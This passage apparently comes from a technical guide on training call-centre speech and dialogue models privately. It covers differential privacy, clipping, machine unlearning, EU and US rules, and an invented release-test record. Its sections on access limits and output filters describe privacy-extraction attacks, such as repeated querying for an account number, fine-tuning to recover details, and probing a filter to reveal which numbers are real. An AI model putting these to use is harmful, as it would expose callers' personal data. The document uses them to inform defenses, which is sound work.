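In each training step, the software takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient, the adjustment to the weights that would lower the loss. The standard private method, DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), computes a separate gradient for every example in the batch. It then shrinks any gradient whose length exceeds a cap, C:

clip(g) = g × min(1, C ÷ length of g)

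Suppose C is 2.5. The agent's greeting produces a gradient of length 2, which the software leaves alone. Static on the line causes the model to get Ruth's surname badly wrong, and this example produces a gradient of length 50, which the software divides by 20.

Next, the software adds up the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise to the total for every weight. The noise has a standard deviation of σ × C, where σ is the *noise multiplier*. The software then divides by the batch size and updates the weights. With a σ of 1, the noise on each weight is about as large as the most that any single example could have added, so it hides whether Ruth's example was there. The model can still learn patterns shared by hundreds of examples in the batch because their gradients add up.

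Even with clipping and noise, each training step reveals a little about the recordings, so a program called a privacy accountant keeps a running total of the privacy loss. Simply adding up the steps overstates that loss. Modern accountants take into account that each batch is a random sample, so any given example is absent from most steps. Because of this sampling, a vendor with more recordings needs less noise for the same total. Trial runs on the same recordings also add to the total, so a vendor that tries twenty learning rates should count all twenty runs.

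The noise affects large models more because it is added to every weight's gradient, so its total length grows with the square root of the number of weights. With 600 million weights, a clipping limit C and a noise multiplier σ of 1, that length is about 24,500 × C, while a batch of 512 clipped gradients can add up to at most 512 × C. The noise partly cancels out over thousands of steps, but people training with differential privacy still usually adjust only a small fraction of the weights.

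### What epsilon promises

The formal definition compares two training sets, D and D′, that are identical except that one includes Ruth's recording and the other does not. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025), in *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*, give the usual version. A training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

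P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

S can stand for anything checkable about the finished model, such as whether it ranks 40718263 first after Ruth's name. If that would happen in one training run in 100 million without her recording, its probability with her recording is at most e^ε times as high, plus δ. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. The limit holds whatever the attacker already knows and whatever method he uses, including future ones.

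The parameter δ (delta) allows for a small chance that the guarantee fails. A procedure that published each recording in full with probability one in a million would satisfy the definition with an ε of 0 and a δ of one in a million. With a million recordings, it would publish one on average. A trainer should therefore set δ well below one divided by the number of recordings.

Differential privacy also limits what an attacker can conclude about whether the model was trained on Ruth's recording. The odds he assigns to this can grow by a factor of at most e^ε. If he starts at 1%, his odds are 1 to 99. With an ε of 1, they can rise to 2.7 to 99, a probability of about 2.7%. With an ε of 10, they can rise to 22,026 to 99, or 99.6%. This calculation leaves out δ and assumes that all the training data about Ruth is in one recording.

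| ε | Highest certainty of membership, starting at 1% | Starting at 50% | Best chance of naming her account number in one guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 73% | 1 in 37 million |
| 3 | 17% | 95% | 1 in 5 million |
| 5 | 60% | 99.3% | 1 in 670,000 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 99.995% | 1 in 4,500 |
| 20 | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% | No limit |

An ε of 10 thus gives almost no formal protection against a membership test, but it still protects an eight-digit number fairly well, because the attacker starts with a one in 100 million chance of guessing it. (With a δ of one in a million, the first two rows of the last column would both be about one in a million.) Details that are easier to guess get much less protection. There are about 29,000 possible birth dates, so an ε of 10 would allow a single guess at Ruth's to succeed 76% of the time.

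These are ceilings, and real attackers may come nowhere near them.

### Whose privacy the guarantee covers

An ε means little unless the supplier states the *unit of privacy*, which is what differs between D and D′. For recorded calls, the unit could be one utterance, one call, one caller or one business. Most software treats each training example as the unit, so if the trainer splits calls into sentences, the guarantee applies to individual sentences.

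*Mind the Privacy Unit!* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the basic rule for converting a per-example guarantee to cover a whole person. If a person has k examples in the data, ε becomes k × ε. For a caller with 40 utterances, not much more than a call like Ruth's would contain, an ε of 10 becomes 400. The δ grows too, by a factor of (e^(kε) − 1) ÷ (e^ε − 1), which in this case has about 170 digits. That pushes any practical δ far above 1, and because δ is a probability, the guarantee is then empty.

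Two utterances are enough to cause most of the loss of protection. If Ruth says her account number and the agent reads it back, an utterance-level ε of 10 becomes 20 for the number, and the last row of the table applies. Tighter formulas exist for DP-SGD, so the actual loss may be smaller than the basic rule suggests. But a trainer who relied on the basic rule and wanted an ε of 10 for a caller with 40 utterances would have to train with an ε of 0.25 per utterance.

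A trainer can protect callers more directly by keeping at most a few examples from each and calculating the privacy guarantee for those examples as a group. Alternatively, the software can draw callers at random instead of recordings, average each caller's gradients, and clip the average. Chua and colleagues tested how much protecting whole people worsens a model by fine-tuning GPT-2, a small 2019 language model, on emails from the energy company Enron. The median sender had two emails, but one had 5,049. Keeping at most ten per sender, they got a perplexity (lower is better) of 19.5 without privacy, 28.5 at an ε of 8 and 35.2 at an ε of 1. On book summaries, with each book as the unit to protect, perplexity rose only from 25.6 to 27.0 at an ε of 8, so the effect varies a great deal with the data.

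Calls are further complicated by having a second speaker. Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues studied the same problem in emails in *It's My Data Too* (2025). If the trainer attributes each email only to its sender, the privacy guarantee for Bob doesn't cover an email in which Alice wishes him a good recovery from surgery. They instead attribute each email to everyone who sent or received it, then train on a subset in which nobody appears more than k times. Finding the largest such subset is computationally hard, but a simple greedy method did about as well as more elaborate ones in most of their tests.

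Applying the same cap to calls would remove nearly all the data. If 500 agents handle a million calls and nobody, including the agents, may appear in more than ten, at most 5,000 calls remain. A vendor will probably cap only the callers, which leaves much weaker protection for the agents, whose names and voices are on thousands of recordings.

The definition that Ganesh and colleagues use also protects only what people wrote, because it treats the record of who wrote to whom as fixed. The equivalent for calls would hide what Ruth told a debt collector but would not formally hide that she had spoken to one. They think this gap is very unlikely to be exploitable in practice, and the known examples are contrived. But if the existence of a call must be kept secret, a buyer should ask for a guarantee that covers adding or removing the caller entirely.

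Protecting all of a bank's calls as one unit, for instance to keep its retention offers from competitors, is rarely practical. A vendor with 40 clients would need enough noise to hide a fortieth of its data, and that much noise would also hide most of what the model should learn.

### What it costs in speech recognition

Early attempts were discouraging. In *An Experimental Study on Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensemble Learning*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) split 800 hours of private audiobook recordings among 15 "teacher" models and had the teachers label other recordings. They added noise to the combined labels rather than to gradients, then trained a final model on the noisy labels. At an ε of 10, the word error rate was 3 to 8 percentage points higher than with noise-free labels, and DP-SGD did even worse. Their δ of one in a thousand was also very loose for a dataset of that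 size.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning for Large ASR Models*, got much better results by training fewer weights. They fine-tuned a pretrained speech encoder with 600 million parameters on LibriSpeech's audiobook recordings, with an ε of 10 per utterance. The table gives the word error rates on LibriSpeech's clean and harder test recordings. All the private methods used about the same amount of computing.

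| Training | Clean | Harder |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, no privacy | 1.9% | 3.4% |
| All weights, private | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Small added matrices only (LoRA), private | 7.0% | 9.9% |
| Bias terms only, private | 6.1% | 9.1% |
| Bias terms only, private, after practice on synthetic speech | 4.6% | 8.1% |

Bias terms are constants that a network adds to its intermediate results, and they make up about 0.4% of the weights. Training them alone gave the worst results of the reduced methods without differential privacy but nearly the best with it, probably because there were so few weights to add noise to. The synthetic speech consisted of 20,000 recordings of seven random words each, so it contained no private information. But the researchers took the words from one of the test sets, which may have slightly improved the result.

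Even the best private model made about 2.4 times as many errors as the ordinary one. Audiobooks are easier to transcribe than telephone calls. The guarantee also covers only one utterance, and the basic rule for extending it to all of a caller's utterances would leave a talkative caller with no guarantee. A vendor protecting everything a caller says would normally lose more accuracy than this.

Apple researchers aimed for that stronger guarantee in *Enabling Differentially Private Federated Learning for Speech Recognition* (Pelikan, Azam and colleagues, 2023; NeurIPS 2025). They simulated federated learning with each speaker as a separate participant and made the speaker the unit of privacy. Their abstract reports an ε of 7.2 with a word error rate 1.3 points higher, or an ε of 4.5 with one 4.6 points higher, but no model they trained had either ε.

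They trained on recordings of 34,753 English speakers from Common Voice, a public collection. With so few speakers, the noise that the model could tolerate hides almost nobody, and ε ranged from about a million to a billion. They also calculated what ε would be if millions more speakers took part. With 200 times as many speakers in a round, each contributes 1/200 as much to the average, so the same noise added to the average hides each one far better. The error rates below come from the runs with 34,753 speakers, where the rate without noise was 19.1%.

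| Word error rate | ε as trained | ε with 1.7 million speakers | ε with 7 million | ε with 70 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.3% | 1.1 billion | – | 1,100 | 270 |
| 20.4% | 120 million | – | 42 | 7.2 |
| 23.7% | 11 million | 72 | 4.5 | – |
| 28.2% | 1.1 million | 6.5 | – | – |

The calculation assumes that the error rate would stay the same with more speakers, which is plausible because more data rarely makes a model worse. On that assumption, the table suggests that a vendor with 1.7 million callers would have to accept about 50% more errors (28.2% against 19.1%) to reach an ε of 6.5. It also suggests that a vendor with 35,000 callers could not get a useful guarantee this way.

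Pelikan and colleagues got these error rates partly by giving each layer of the network its own cap. Some layers' updates were about ten times as large as others', and under a single cap the noise swamped the small ones. At the noise level in the table's second row, the error rate was 31.1% with a single cap and 20.4% with a separate cap for each layer.

That recipe can fail on newer models that join a speech encoder to a language model. In *Component-Aware Differential Privacy for Federated Multilingual Speech-LLMs*, a September study from the telephone company Telefónica, Luque, López and Sant (2026) tested it on three such models with audiobook recordings in eight languages. One model joined Whisper's encoder to TinyLlama, a small language model. When both parts were trained, the word error rate was 19.6% with one cap for the whole model, 30.5% with a cap for each layer in proportion to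 its size, and 99.4% with the same cap for every layer. Separate allowances for the encoder and the language model brought the rate back down to 19.9%, close to the 18.4% without privacy. On Voxtral, a speech model with 3 billion parameters, the best private version had an error rate of 14.1%, against 13.6% for the non-private one.

Those losses look small because little noise was added. Luque and colleagues don't publish an ε, but they report a noise multiplier of 0.1 and 40 rounds, with about 94 of the 316 speakers in each round. By a rough calculation, each round that includes a speaker adds about 1 ÷ (2 × 0.1²) = 50 to that speaker's ε. The average speaker is in twelve rounds, but the guarantee also has to cover speakers who happen to be in more than twenty, so ε comes out above 1,000. They also calculate that their method adds 4.47 times as much noise to the encoder relative to its cap,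 and so protects voices better. But both settings are weak, and the comparison doesn't show that an attack on the voices would fail.

One model, which used the language model EuroLLM, had a lower error rate when trained with differential privacy than without it, 14.6% against 17.6%. The ordinary version had a badly chosen learning rate for its encoder, and with a better one its error rate fell to about 12%. A buyer who reads that differential privacy improved a model should ask how carefully the supplier tuned the version without it.

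### What it costs in dialogue models

The recent study closest to a call-centre bot is *PrivMedChat* (Bhujel, 2026), which fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on conversations between doctors and patients, from which Presidio had already removed identifiers. The model first learned from doctors' replies. A second model then learned to score replies by comparing doctors' answers with amateurish ones, and finally the dialogue model learned to produce replies that scored well. All three stages used patients' conversations, so Bhujel trained each with differential privacy and added up the privacy losses. The total ε ranged from 1 to 7, with one training example as the unit of privacy.

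Private fine-tuning reduced quality little or not at all on some measures. The private models' replies overlapped with the doctors' almost as much as the ordinary fine-tuned model's did, and a panel of other language models rated a privately fine-tuned version slightly higher than the ordinary one, 2.48 to 2.40. Perplexity on the doctors' replies fell from 37.3 to 20.0 with ordinary fine-tuning and to between 24.3 and 25.3 with private fine-tuning, so the private models kept about 70 to 75% of the improvement.

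On 500 questions about medical research, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 55% to 64%, but the models trained with differential privacy scored only 53% to 55%. Like the original model, they answered "yes" to nearly every question. A bot that talks like a bank's agents but has learned little about the bank's procedures would be of little use. The results hardly changed between an ε of 1 and an ε of 7, so there was little reason to choose 7, which gives a weaker privacy guarantee.

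Bhujel's privacy tests can't show whether the noise helped, because the ordinary models passed them too. Membership tests on the ordinary fine-tuned model had an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.55, about the same as on the private ones, and no model reproduced any of the 25 planted canaries. Membership tests were close to chance even on a model that Bhujel deliberately overtrained for 20 passes over the data, which suggests the tests were too weak to detect memorization. The only evidence that the private models protect patients better is the mathematical guarantee. That guarantee covers one example at a time, so it is weaker for a patient whose conversation supplied several examples.

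Better algorithms are slowly reducing the loss of quality caused by private training. In *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues (2025) used a second program to adjust the caps and the noise during training. Over more than 1,600 runs on models of up to 7 billion parameters, this lowered perplexity by 5.4% on average. By comparison, perplexity in Bhujel's private models was at least 22% higher than in the ordinary one.

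No published study has used differential privacy to train a model to fill in forms from calls. This task may suit private training better than answering medical questions does. Every example teaches the model to copy numbers from a conversation into a form, so the noise added during training should leave that skill mostly intact while hiding the link between any one caller's name and number.

### Clipping without the noise

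Most of the accuracy loss comes from the noise, so some trainers clip gradients and leave the noise out. Wang and colleagues tried this in 2023 with their sped-up canaries. When they clipped each example's gradient, exposure stayed at around 1 bit, about chance level, even for canaries planted 16 times. Without clipping, the larger model had memorized those canaries almost every time.

Clipping each example's gradient separately is slow because the hardware normally computes one combined gradient for several examples at once. Wang and colleagues therefore also tried *per-core clipping*, which clips the average gradient on each processor core. Large training runs split each batch across many cores, and each core already computes this average for its own few examples, so clipping it adds almost no computation.

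| Model | Clipping | Word error rate | Training steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million parameters | None | 4.44% | 2.50 |
| 300 million parameters | Per example | 4.95% | 1.74 |
| 300 million parameters | Per core | 4.57% | 2.55 |
| 600 million parameters | None | 4.00% | 2.03 |
| 600 million parameters | Per example | 4.09% | 0.95 |
| 600 million parameters | Per core | 3.87% | 1.96 |

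In 2024, Wang and colleagues repeated the per-core test on a model of the larger size. The average exposure was 1.0 for canaries planted up to four times, 1.5 for those planted eight times and 2.1 for those planted sixteen times. The model output no text for most of the fast recordings, which is appropriate because the speech was unintelligible.

Per-core clipping also made the models slightly more accurate. On LibriSpeech's harder recordings, the word error rate fell from 3.99% to 3.80%. In models trained on real voice searches, it fell from 4.0% to 3.8% in one case, and recognition of rare words mostly improved. The researchers suspect that clipping limits the influence of unusual recordings, such as music or foreign speech. Customer calls contain a lot of both, so a vendor has a good reason to clip even if it cares only about accuracy.

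Clipping alone, however, gives no meaningful differential privacy guarantee, according to Wang and colleagues. The cap limits how much Ruth's example can change the weights in one step but does not hide the change. Someone who knew every other example and the order of the batches could rerun the training without hers, and any difference in the weights would reveal that it had been used. Small changes also add up, so a secret that appears in 312 targets, as Ruth's number could in a badly prepared dataset, can push the weights the same way 312 times.

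With per-core clipping, one unusual example can dominate its core's average gradient, and the protection weakens as each core handles more examples. Wang and colleagues measured exposure with four examples per core but trained their voice-search models with 8 to 32, so a vendor that trains with 32 should not rely on their exposure results.

A supplier that says it uses gradient clipping may mean that it clips the gradient of the whole batch, a routine way to keep training stable. This scales down every example's contribution by the same factor, so it doesn't stop one example from dominating the batch. A buyer should ask whether the supplier clips per example, per core or per batch, and how many examples each clipped gradient covers.

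These tests covered only speech recognition, so a vendor that clips gradients while training a form-filling model would have to plant its own canaries to find out whether clipping limits memorization in that model.

### Does a large epsilon protect anyone?

Some researchers hold that only differential privacy gives real assurance. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal point out that informal privacy methods have repeatedly failed when attackers knew more than expected. For example, a speech recognition model that Google's researchers trained to ignore silent gaps still revealed names when tested with other noises. A mathematical guarantee would have covered every kind of noise, including untested ones.

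This argument is strong when ε is small, but the ε of published speech models is mostly large. Liu and colleagues cite a 2023 guide that classes an ε of 10 as "reasonable", and Pelikan and colleagues treat 10 as the limit of practical use. An ε of 10 formally allows an attacker to go from 1% to 99.6% certainty. At an ε of 1,000 or a million, the guarantee doesn't rule out anything a caller would worry about.

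In practice, private training often seems to work even when ε is large. In *Sotto Voce*, Shoemate, Jett and colleagues (2022) trained a small speech model on audiobooks and half an hour of informal classroom speech by one person, JB. Ordinary training made the model so much better at recognising JB's speech that an observer could easily have guessed that JB was in the data. With private training, the model was no better on JB than if JB had been left out. However, ε was 100 for every step, and the researchers call the total far too large for releasing a model. The test was a simple comparison of accuracy, and a determined attacker would use a stronger one.

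*Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) offers an explanation. The formal guarantee has to hold against someone who knows every other record in the training set. A realistic attacker has only a general idea of the data, and his uncertainty about the other records makes it harder to tell whether a particular record is there. This explanation applies well to Ruth's former husband, but much less well to a departing employee who has kept a copy of most of the vendor's recordings.

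An older study, *Stolen Memories* (2019), attacked privately trained models using their weights and reached a more cautious conclusion, that the practical benefits of a large ε "cannot be taken for granted".

Measured attacks can narrow the range of possible values for a model's privacy loss. Under differential privacy, the share of members an attack catches is at most e^ε times its false-alarm rate, plus δ. The best test by Teixeira and colleagues caught 24% of training recordings at a false-alarm rate of 1%, so the privacy loss of that model, which had no formal protection, was at least ln(24), or about 3.2. A privacy accountant gives the upper limit on the loss, and the strongest attack so far gives the lower limit. The gap between them is very large for a model with an ε of 1,000 that resists every known attack, and better attacks can only raise the lower limit.

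A model trained with an ε in the thousands, like one trained with clipping alone, may be safe in practice, but the evidence for this comes from testing, so a vendor who mentions differential privacy should still have to provide test results. With an ε of about 1 to 3 for each caller, the guarantee also limits the success of attacks that don't exist yet, which testing can't do. Per-core clipping adds so little computation that a vendor has no reason to leave it out, whether or not it also adds noise.

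The same difficulty arises when noise is added to the recordings instead of during training. *Can We Share Speech Data With Differential Privacy?* (2026) added noise to the embedding that tells a speech generator whose voice to imitate, then measured how easily speaker-recognition software could still match the voices. Changing ε affected the matching only above about 2,600. Below that, the researchers suspect, the noise pushed the embedding so far from normal that the generator produced generic speech. A vendor that wanted natural-sounding recordings would have to choose an ε too large to give meaningful formal protection.

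### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy hides what depends on one person's data, so it does not hide a fact that many people supply. If thirty parents ring a school's payment line and mention that the head teacher's husband has died, the model can learn it from their calls, though the head teacher may never have called. With an ε of 1 per caller, the basic group privacy rule gives the fact an ε of 30, which is no protection. Similarly, if Ruth's sister discusses Ruth's debts on her own calls, Ruth's guarantee covers those calls only if the trainer also attributes them to Ruth, but ordinary call records don't list the people callers talk about.

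The protection also limits what a model learns from callers whose speech is unusual. Shoemate and colleagues' method kept what was common to all the speakers, so the model learned almost nothing from the only informal speech in its data. A model trained this way on calls would probably improve least for callers with rare accents or speech disorders, unless the data included many people who spoke like them. This loss may not be visible if a vendor reports only an average word error rate.

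A differential privacy guarantee covers only the training stages in which the software clipped gradients and added noise. Pelikan and colleagues first trained their model on 100 hours of audiobooks without differential privacy, which exposed no callers' data. But a vendor might pretrain an encoder on ten million calls without differential privacy, privately fine-tune it on 100,000 more, and quote only the ε of the fine-tuning. That ε would not protect a caller who appears only in the pretraining data. A buyer should ask for an ε that covers every stage that used callers' data, together with its δ, its unit of privacy, and the number of people in the run that produced it.

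## Release, access limits and deletion after training

After training a model on Ruth's calls, a vendor can still control who may query the model and what they get back. It also has to decide what to do if Ruth asks for her calls to be removed.

### Which attacks survive a text-only interface

The simplest access limit is to return text without token probabilities. Furukawa and Oprea compare four earlier extraction attacks on language models. Two need token probabilities, one needs only ordinary output, and one needs an interface for fine-tuning the model. The table shows what access is needed for the attacks that matter for call recordings.

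| Attack | Access it needs | If the vendor withholds probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking every possible birth date or account number | Scores for text that the attacker supplies | Stops |
| Furukawa and Oprea's search for a named person's details | The likeliest tokens at each step | Weakens: plain sampling recovers far fewer details |
| Completing a booking bot's record | Raw prompts, plus probabilities to rank the results | Still produces guesses, but the attacker can't rank them |
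| Noise masking | Audio in, transcript out | Continues |
| Finding out whether a speaker's voice trained a text-to-speech model | Generated audio | Continues |
| Fine-tuning the model to bring back personal details | A fine-tuning interface | Continues |

Showing only the 20 likeliest tokens gives little protection, as the test on Google's Gemini found.

In the fine-tuning attack by Chen and colleagues, the attacker trains a model on a few real names paired with those people's details so that it will supply the details of others. Chen and colleagues used the attack on data from a model's original training, not on private conversations, but a vendor that lets clients adapt a shared model to their own calls gives those clients the access the attack needs.

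An attacker who sees only text can also ask the same question repeatedly. If the model gives Ruth's account number once in 1,000 answers, he needs about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it. He then has to pick it out from the wrong ones. With a limit of 100 requests a day, this would take him a month, and 3,000 near-identical questions about one woman should stand out in the vendor's logs.

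### What output filters catch

An output filter checks each answer for personal identifiers before the user receives it. Vendors can build one from the detectors that clean training data, but such a filter would probably miss the same things those detectors miss, including many locations and any life story that identifies a caller without naming her.

The filter also has to let the bot read Ruth's own number back to her. A workable rule is to block any identifier that appears in neither the current conversation nor the customer record the bank's software opened for the call. This would stop the bot from giving 40718263 to a stranger who hadn't typed it. It would not stop the bot from confirming the number to a user who types it and asks whether it is Ruth's, and it might miss digits written as words or in reverse.

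A filter that blocks only a stored list of real account numbers would create a new leak, because an attacker could ask the bot to repeat one eight-digit number after another, and any number it refused would be real. Bots that generate speech directly are harder to filter, because the vendor has to transcribe the speech before checking it, and transcription garbles names.

### Shared models and released weights

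When one model serves many businesses, each client's staff can query a model trained on the other clients' calls and check its answers against their own customer database. The vendor can avoid this by giving every client the same base model, trained on no customer calls, plus a small set of added weights trained only on that client's calls. Only users of that client's tools could then extract information about its callers. But a small client has few calls, and training on a small dataset increases memorization.

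Releasing the weights removes every access limit, and the vendor can't recall the copies when researchers invent a better attack. If a model will be released publicly or run on a client's own machines, the only relevant leakage tests are those done with full access and no filter.

### When a caller asks for deletion

In the EU, companies often justify training on personal data as a *legitimate interest*, a legal basis that doesn't require consent. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, notes in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that people then have a right to object. The French regulator holds in *CNIL's Recommendations on AI and the GDPR* that people's rights extend to the model itself unless it is anonymous, though it accepts that these rights may be difficult to exercise.

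Deleting a caller's recordings can be difficult because the vendor first has to find them. A vendor that discarded the key linking calls to callers, which is otherwise good practice, needs the bank to look up when the person called. Deleting the recordings does not change the model's weights, and the vendor has three ways to deal with those.

The most reliable way to remove a caller's data from a model is to retrain without her calls, starting from the last version that was not trained on them. If the vendor fine-tuned a public model, it has to repeat only the fine-tuning. If it also pretrained an encoder on ten million calls including hers, it has to repeat nearly all the training. Vendors would probably collect deletion requests and retrain every few months, so the caller would have to wait. Retraining also requires the other callers' data, so a vendor that deletes all audio after thirty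 days can't do it.

Another option is to continue training on new calls so that the model forgets the old ones. *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* found that models do forget examples they stop seeing, but not when the researchers removed the randomness from training. In the OpenAI experiments with planted codes, the earliest codes were the most exposed when the learning rate shrank during training. A vendor therefore could not promise a caller a date by which her number would be gone from the model.

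### Unlearning a speaker

The remaining option is *machine unlearning*, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. In October 2026, Ok, Han and colleagues tried to make a speech recognition model forget whole speakers while still transcribing their speech well (*Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR*).

In one study, researchers fine-tuned HuBERT, a pretrained speech encoder, on 100 speakers from VCTK, a collection of English speakers reading sentences in good recording conditions. The model then had to forget five of them. The encoder processes sound in successive layers. At the sixth layer, a classifier could still tell that the model had trained on those five speakers, but it did little better than chance on a model trained without them, so the researchers worked on that layer.

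First they trained a small add-on that turns the layer's output into an embedding of the speaker's voice, and located the centre of each forgotten speaker's cluster of embeddings. They then trained the encoder for 25 more passes. The usual transcription loss, on the other 95 speakers only, kept the model accurate, and an extra loss pushed the forgotten recordings away from their centres:

forgetting loss = softplus((cos(z, c) − m) ÷ τ)

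Here z is a recording's embedding, c is the centre, and cos measures how closely their directions match. The margin m was 0, and τ sets how sharply the loss rises. Softplus is a smooth function that approaches zero for very negative inputs, so the loss shrinks as the embedding turns away from the centre.

To test whether the encoder had forgotten five speakers, the researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise training speakers from the encoder's internal output and ran it on new recordings of those five. The target was the score of a model retrained without them. The researchers measured general accuracy on another 8 speakers, whom no model had trained on.

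| Model | Word error rate, forgotten speakers | Word error rate, unseen speakers | Membership score, forgotten speakers | Membership score, the other 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.90% | 7.69% | 60.1 | 70.4 |
| Retrained without the five | 11.05% | 7.06% | 52.7 | 69.8 |
| Continued ordinary fine-tuning | 8.58% | 6.36% | 60.5 | 70.8 |
| Gradient ascent, an older unlearning method | 99.61% | 6.57% | 64.4 | 78.0 |
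| New method | 9.55% | 7.30% | 52.6 | 74.8 |

The new method brought the membership score almost exactly to that of a model retrained without the forgotten speakers. Continued fine-tuning did not change the score, which is further evidence against relying on later training to make a model forget examples. Gradient ascent ruined transcription of the forgotten speakers, so a bot treated this way would no longer understand those customers when they called.

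The error rate on unseen speakers fell from 7.69% to 7.30% after forgetting, but the extra training passes account for that drop. Continued fine-tuning without forgetting lowered it to 6.36%, so forgetting left the error rate roughly one percentage point higher.

The evidence of forgetting is weaker than the matching scores suggest. The test covered five voices and used one simple classifier, and a stronger classifier might still find a trace. Ok and colleagues did not try to recover words by noise masking or any other method. Their unlearning method acts on the voice, so it may not affect a link between Ruth's name and her account number. It also made the other 95 speakers easier to recognise, raising their score from 70.4 to 74.8, and every dedicated unlearning method the researchers tried had a similar side effect. Retraining is still the only remedy a vendor can rely on for a leaked account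 number.

This kind of unlearning also requires recordings of the person whose data is being removed, so a vendor that has already deleted Ruth's audio can no longer use this method for her.

Deleting a customer's calls from a model can reveal whose calls were removed. A client who kept the old version has two models that differ mainly in that customer's calls. Having an almost identical reference model like this made Banaei and colleagues' membership test much stronger. Handling many deletion requests in one update and withdrawing the old version would reduce this risk.

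### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, doesn't apply to anonymous data, so a vendor benefits greatly if it can show that its model is anonymous. Under the EDPB opinion, regulators can't assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous and must assess each case.

A model built to give out details of people in its training data is never anonymous. The opinion's examples include a generative model fine-tuned to mimic a person's voice, so a bot that speaks in the cloned voice of one of the bank's agents would not be anonymous. Any other model is anonymous only if, for every person in the data, the likelihood of someone extracting their details directly from the model and the likelihood of someone obtaining them through queries, intentionally or not, are both insignificant. The assessment has to cover all the means that the trainer or anyone else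 is reasonably likely to use, including direct access to the model.

The opinion gives no number for "insignificant", but the words "any data subject" rule out relying on averages. If noise masking recovered the names of 1,000 callers from a million calls, the model would fail even if it were safe for the other 99.9% of callers.

Regulators may expect less testing of a model that only employees can reach than of a public one. The documents they should ideally find include:

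- the kinds of attacker the trainer considered, and the measures taken for each source of data
- the ratio of training data to model parameters
- who tested the model, when, how and how thoroughly, with the results
- what the trainer told the businesses using the model about the remaining risk

Passing a leakage test is evidence only against the attacks the test covered. If a regulator can't confirm from the trainer's documents that the measures worked, it can find that the trainer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted any data from the model.

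If a vendor unlawfully trained a model on customer calls and the model retains personal data, the bank should have checked where the data came from before using the model. If the model is truly anonymous, the unlawful training doesn't make its later use unlawful.

CNIL turned this into a working method in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). Its warning signs include names, voice extracts and exact birth dates in the data, repeated records, fine-tuning on personal data, and training without differential privacy. A call-centre model would typically show most of them, so its trainer should run attacks, starting with the easiest. CNIL also allows a vendor to put a model that isn't anonymous inside a system with strong protections. Use of the system may then fall outside the GDPR, but only after attack tests on the whole system, and the analysis must account for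 known ways to bypass output filters. The weights the vendor holds remain personal data, so Ruth keeps her rights against the vendor.

In July 2026 the EDPB adopted draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, which were open for comment until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. While the vendor works on the bank's behalf, the bank's knowledge counts in deciding whether data is anonymous for the vendor. The bank can probably use the time of the call to match a redacted transcript to Ruth, which would make the transcript personal data for the vendor too.

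The draft lists partners, friends and neighbours as people who might identify someone. In one example, a research institute can leave them out of its assessment because they are very unlikely to see its data. A bank with a public phone bot must consider them because Ruth's former husband can call it. Contract terms that forbid clients from attacking the model help, but they are not enough on their own.

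The draft also suggests comparing what someone can infer from data with and without a person's records. Reference models and differential privacy rest on the same comparison for models, so a trainer's technical tests can serve as legal evidence. In another example, which supports replacing real details with invented ones, an attacker infers employees' salaries and gets one right but can't tell which. The draft does not count this as a breach of anonymity.

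The rules on permission to train may change sooner than the test of anonymity. On 21 October 2026 the EU's member states agreed their negotiating position on a package of amendments, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). A new article would state that developers may process personal data for AI on the basis of legitimate interest (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). The package is not yet law, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the member states would keep the existing definition of personal data, so a model that retains Ruth's number would still hold her personal data.

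### American deletion orders

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has dealt with trained models through orders against individual companies. In 2023 the government accused Amazon of keeping voice recordings and transcripts from its Alexa assistant, including children's, after promising to delete them on request. Amazon neither admitted nor denied this, but agreed to pay $25 million under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023).

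The order forbids Amazon from using deleted recordings to create or improve any "data product", which includes any model developed from them. But the same clause lets Amazon keep using data products made before the deletion. If the bank's vendor were under this order, it would have to delete Ruth's recording but could keep the model it had already trained on the recording.

Other FTC orders have gone further. In 2021 the commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face-recognition models built from its users' pictures. On the day it announced the Alexa case, it also announced a settlement requiring Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, to delete models and algorithms derived from videos that its staff had unlawfully viewed. Neither case involved phone calls, but they show that a US regulator can make a company delete a model. A vendor that can't list which models used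 which recordings would struggle to comply without deleting all its models.

### A release record

The record below describes an invented model that fills in the bank's forms from calls. The vendor trained it on a million examples in three passes, without differential privacy, and wants to offer it to all its clients through a text-only interface. An outside laboratory tested the final weights in November 2026, with the output filter switched off except where stated. The vendor set the limits in the last column before testing. About one group in 300 would exceed the 2-bit limit by chance alone.

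| Test | Tester's access | Result | What stops the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 filtered calls checked against the audio | Files and recordings | 38 of about 2,000 identifiers missed, none in a form | Any account number in a form but not in its transcript |
| 300 planted callers in 12 groups of 25, number hidden | Token probabilities | Median exposure 0.6 to 1.6 bits in 11 groups; 5.2 bits for numbers that nobody said, planted 16 times | A median above 2 bits in any group |
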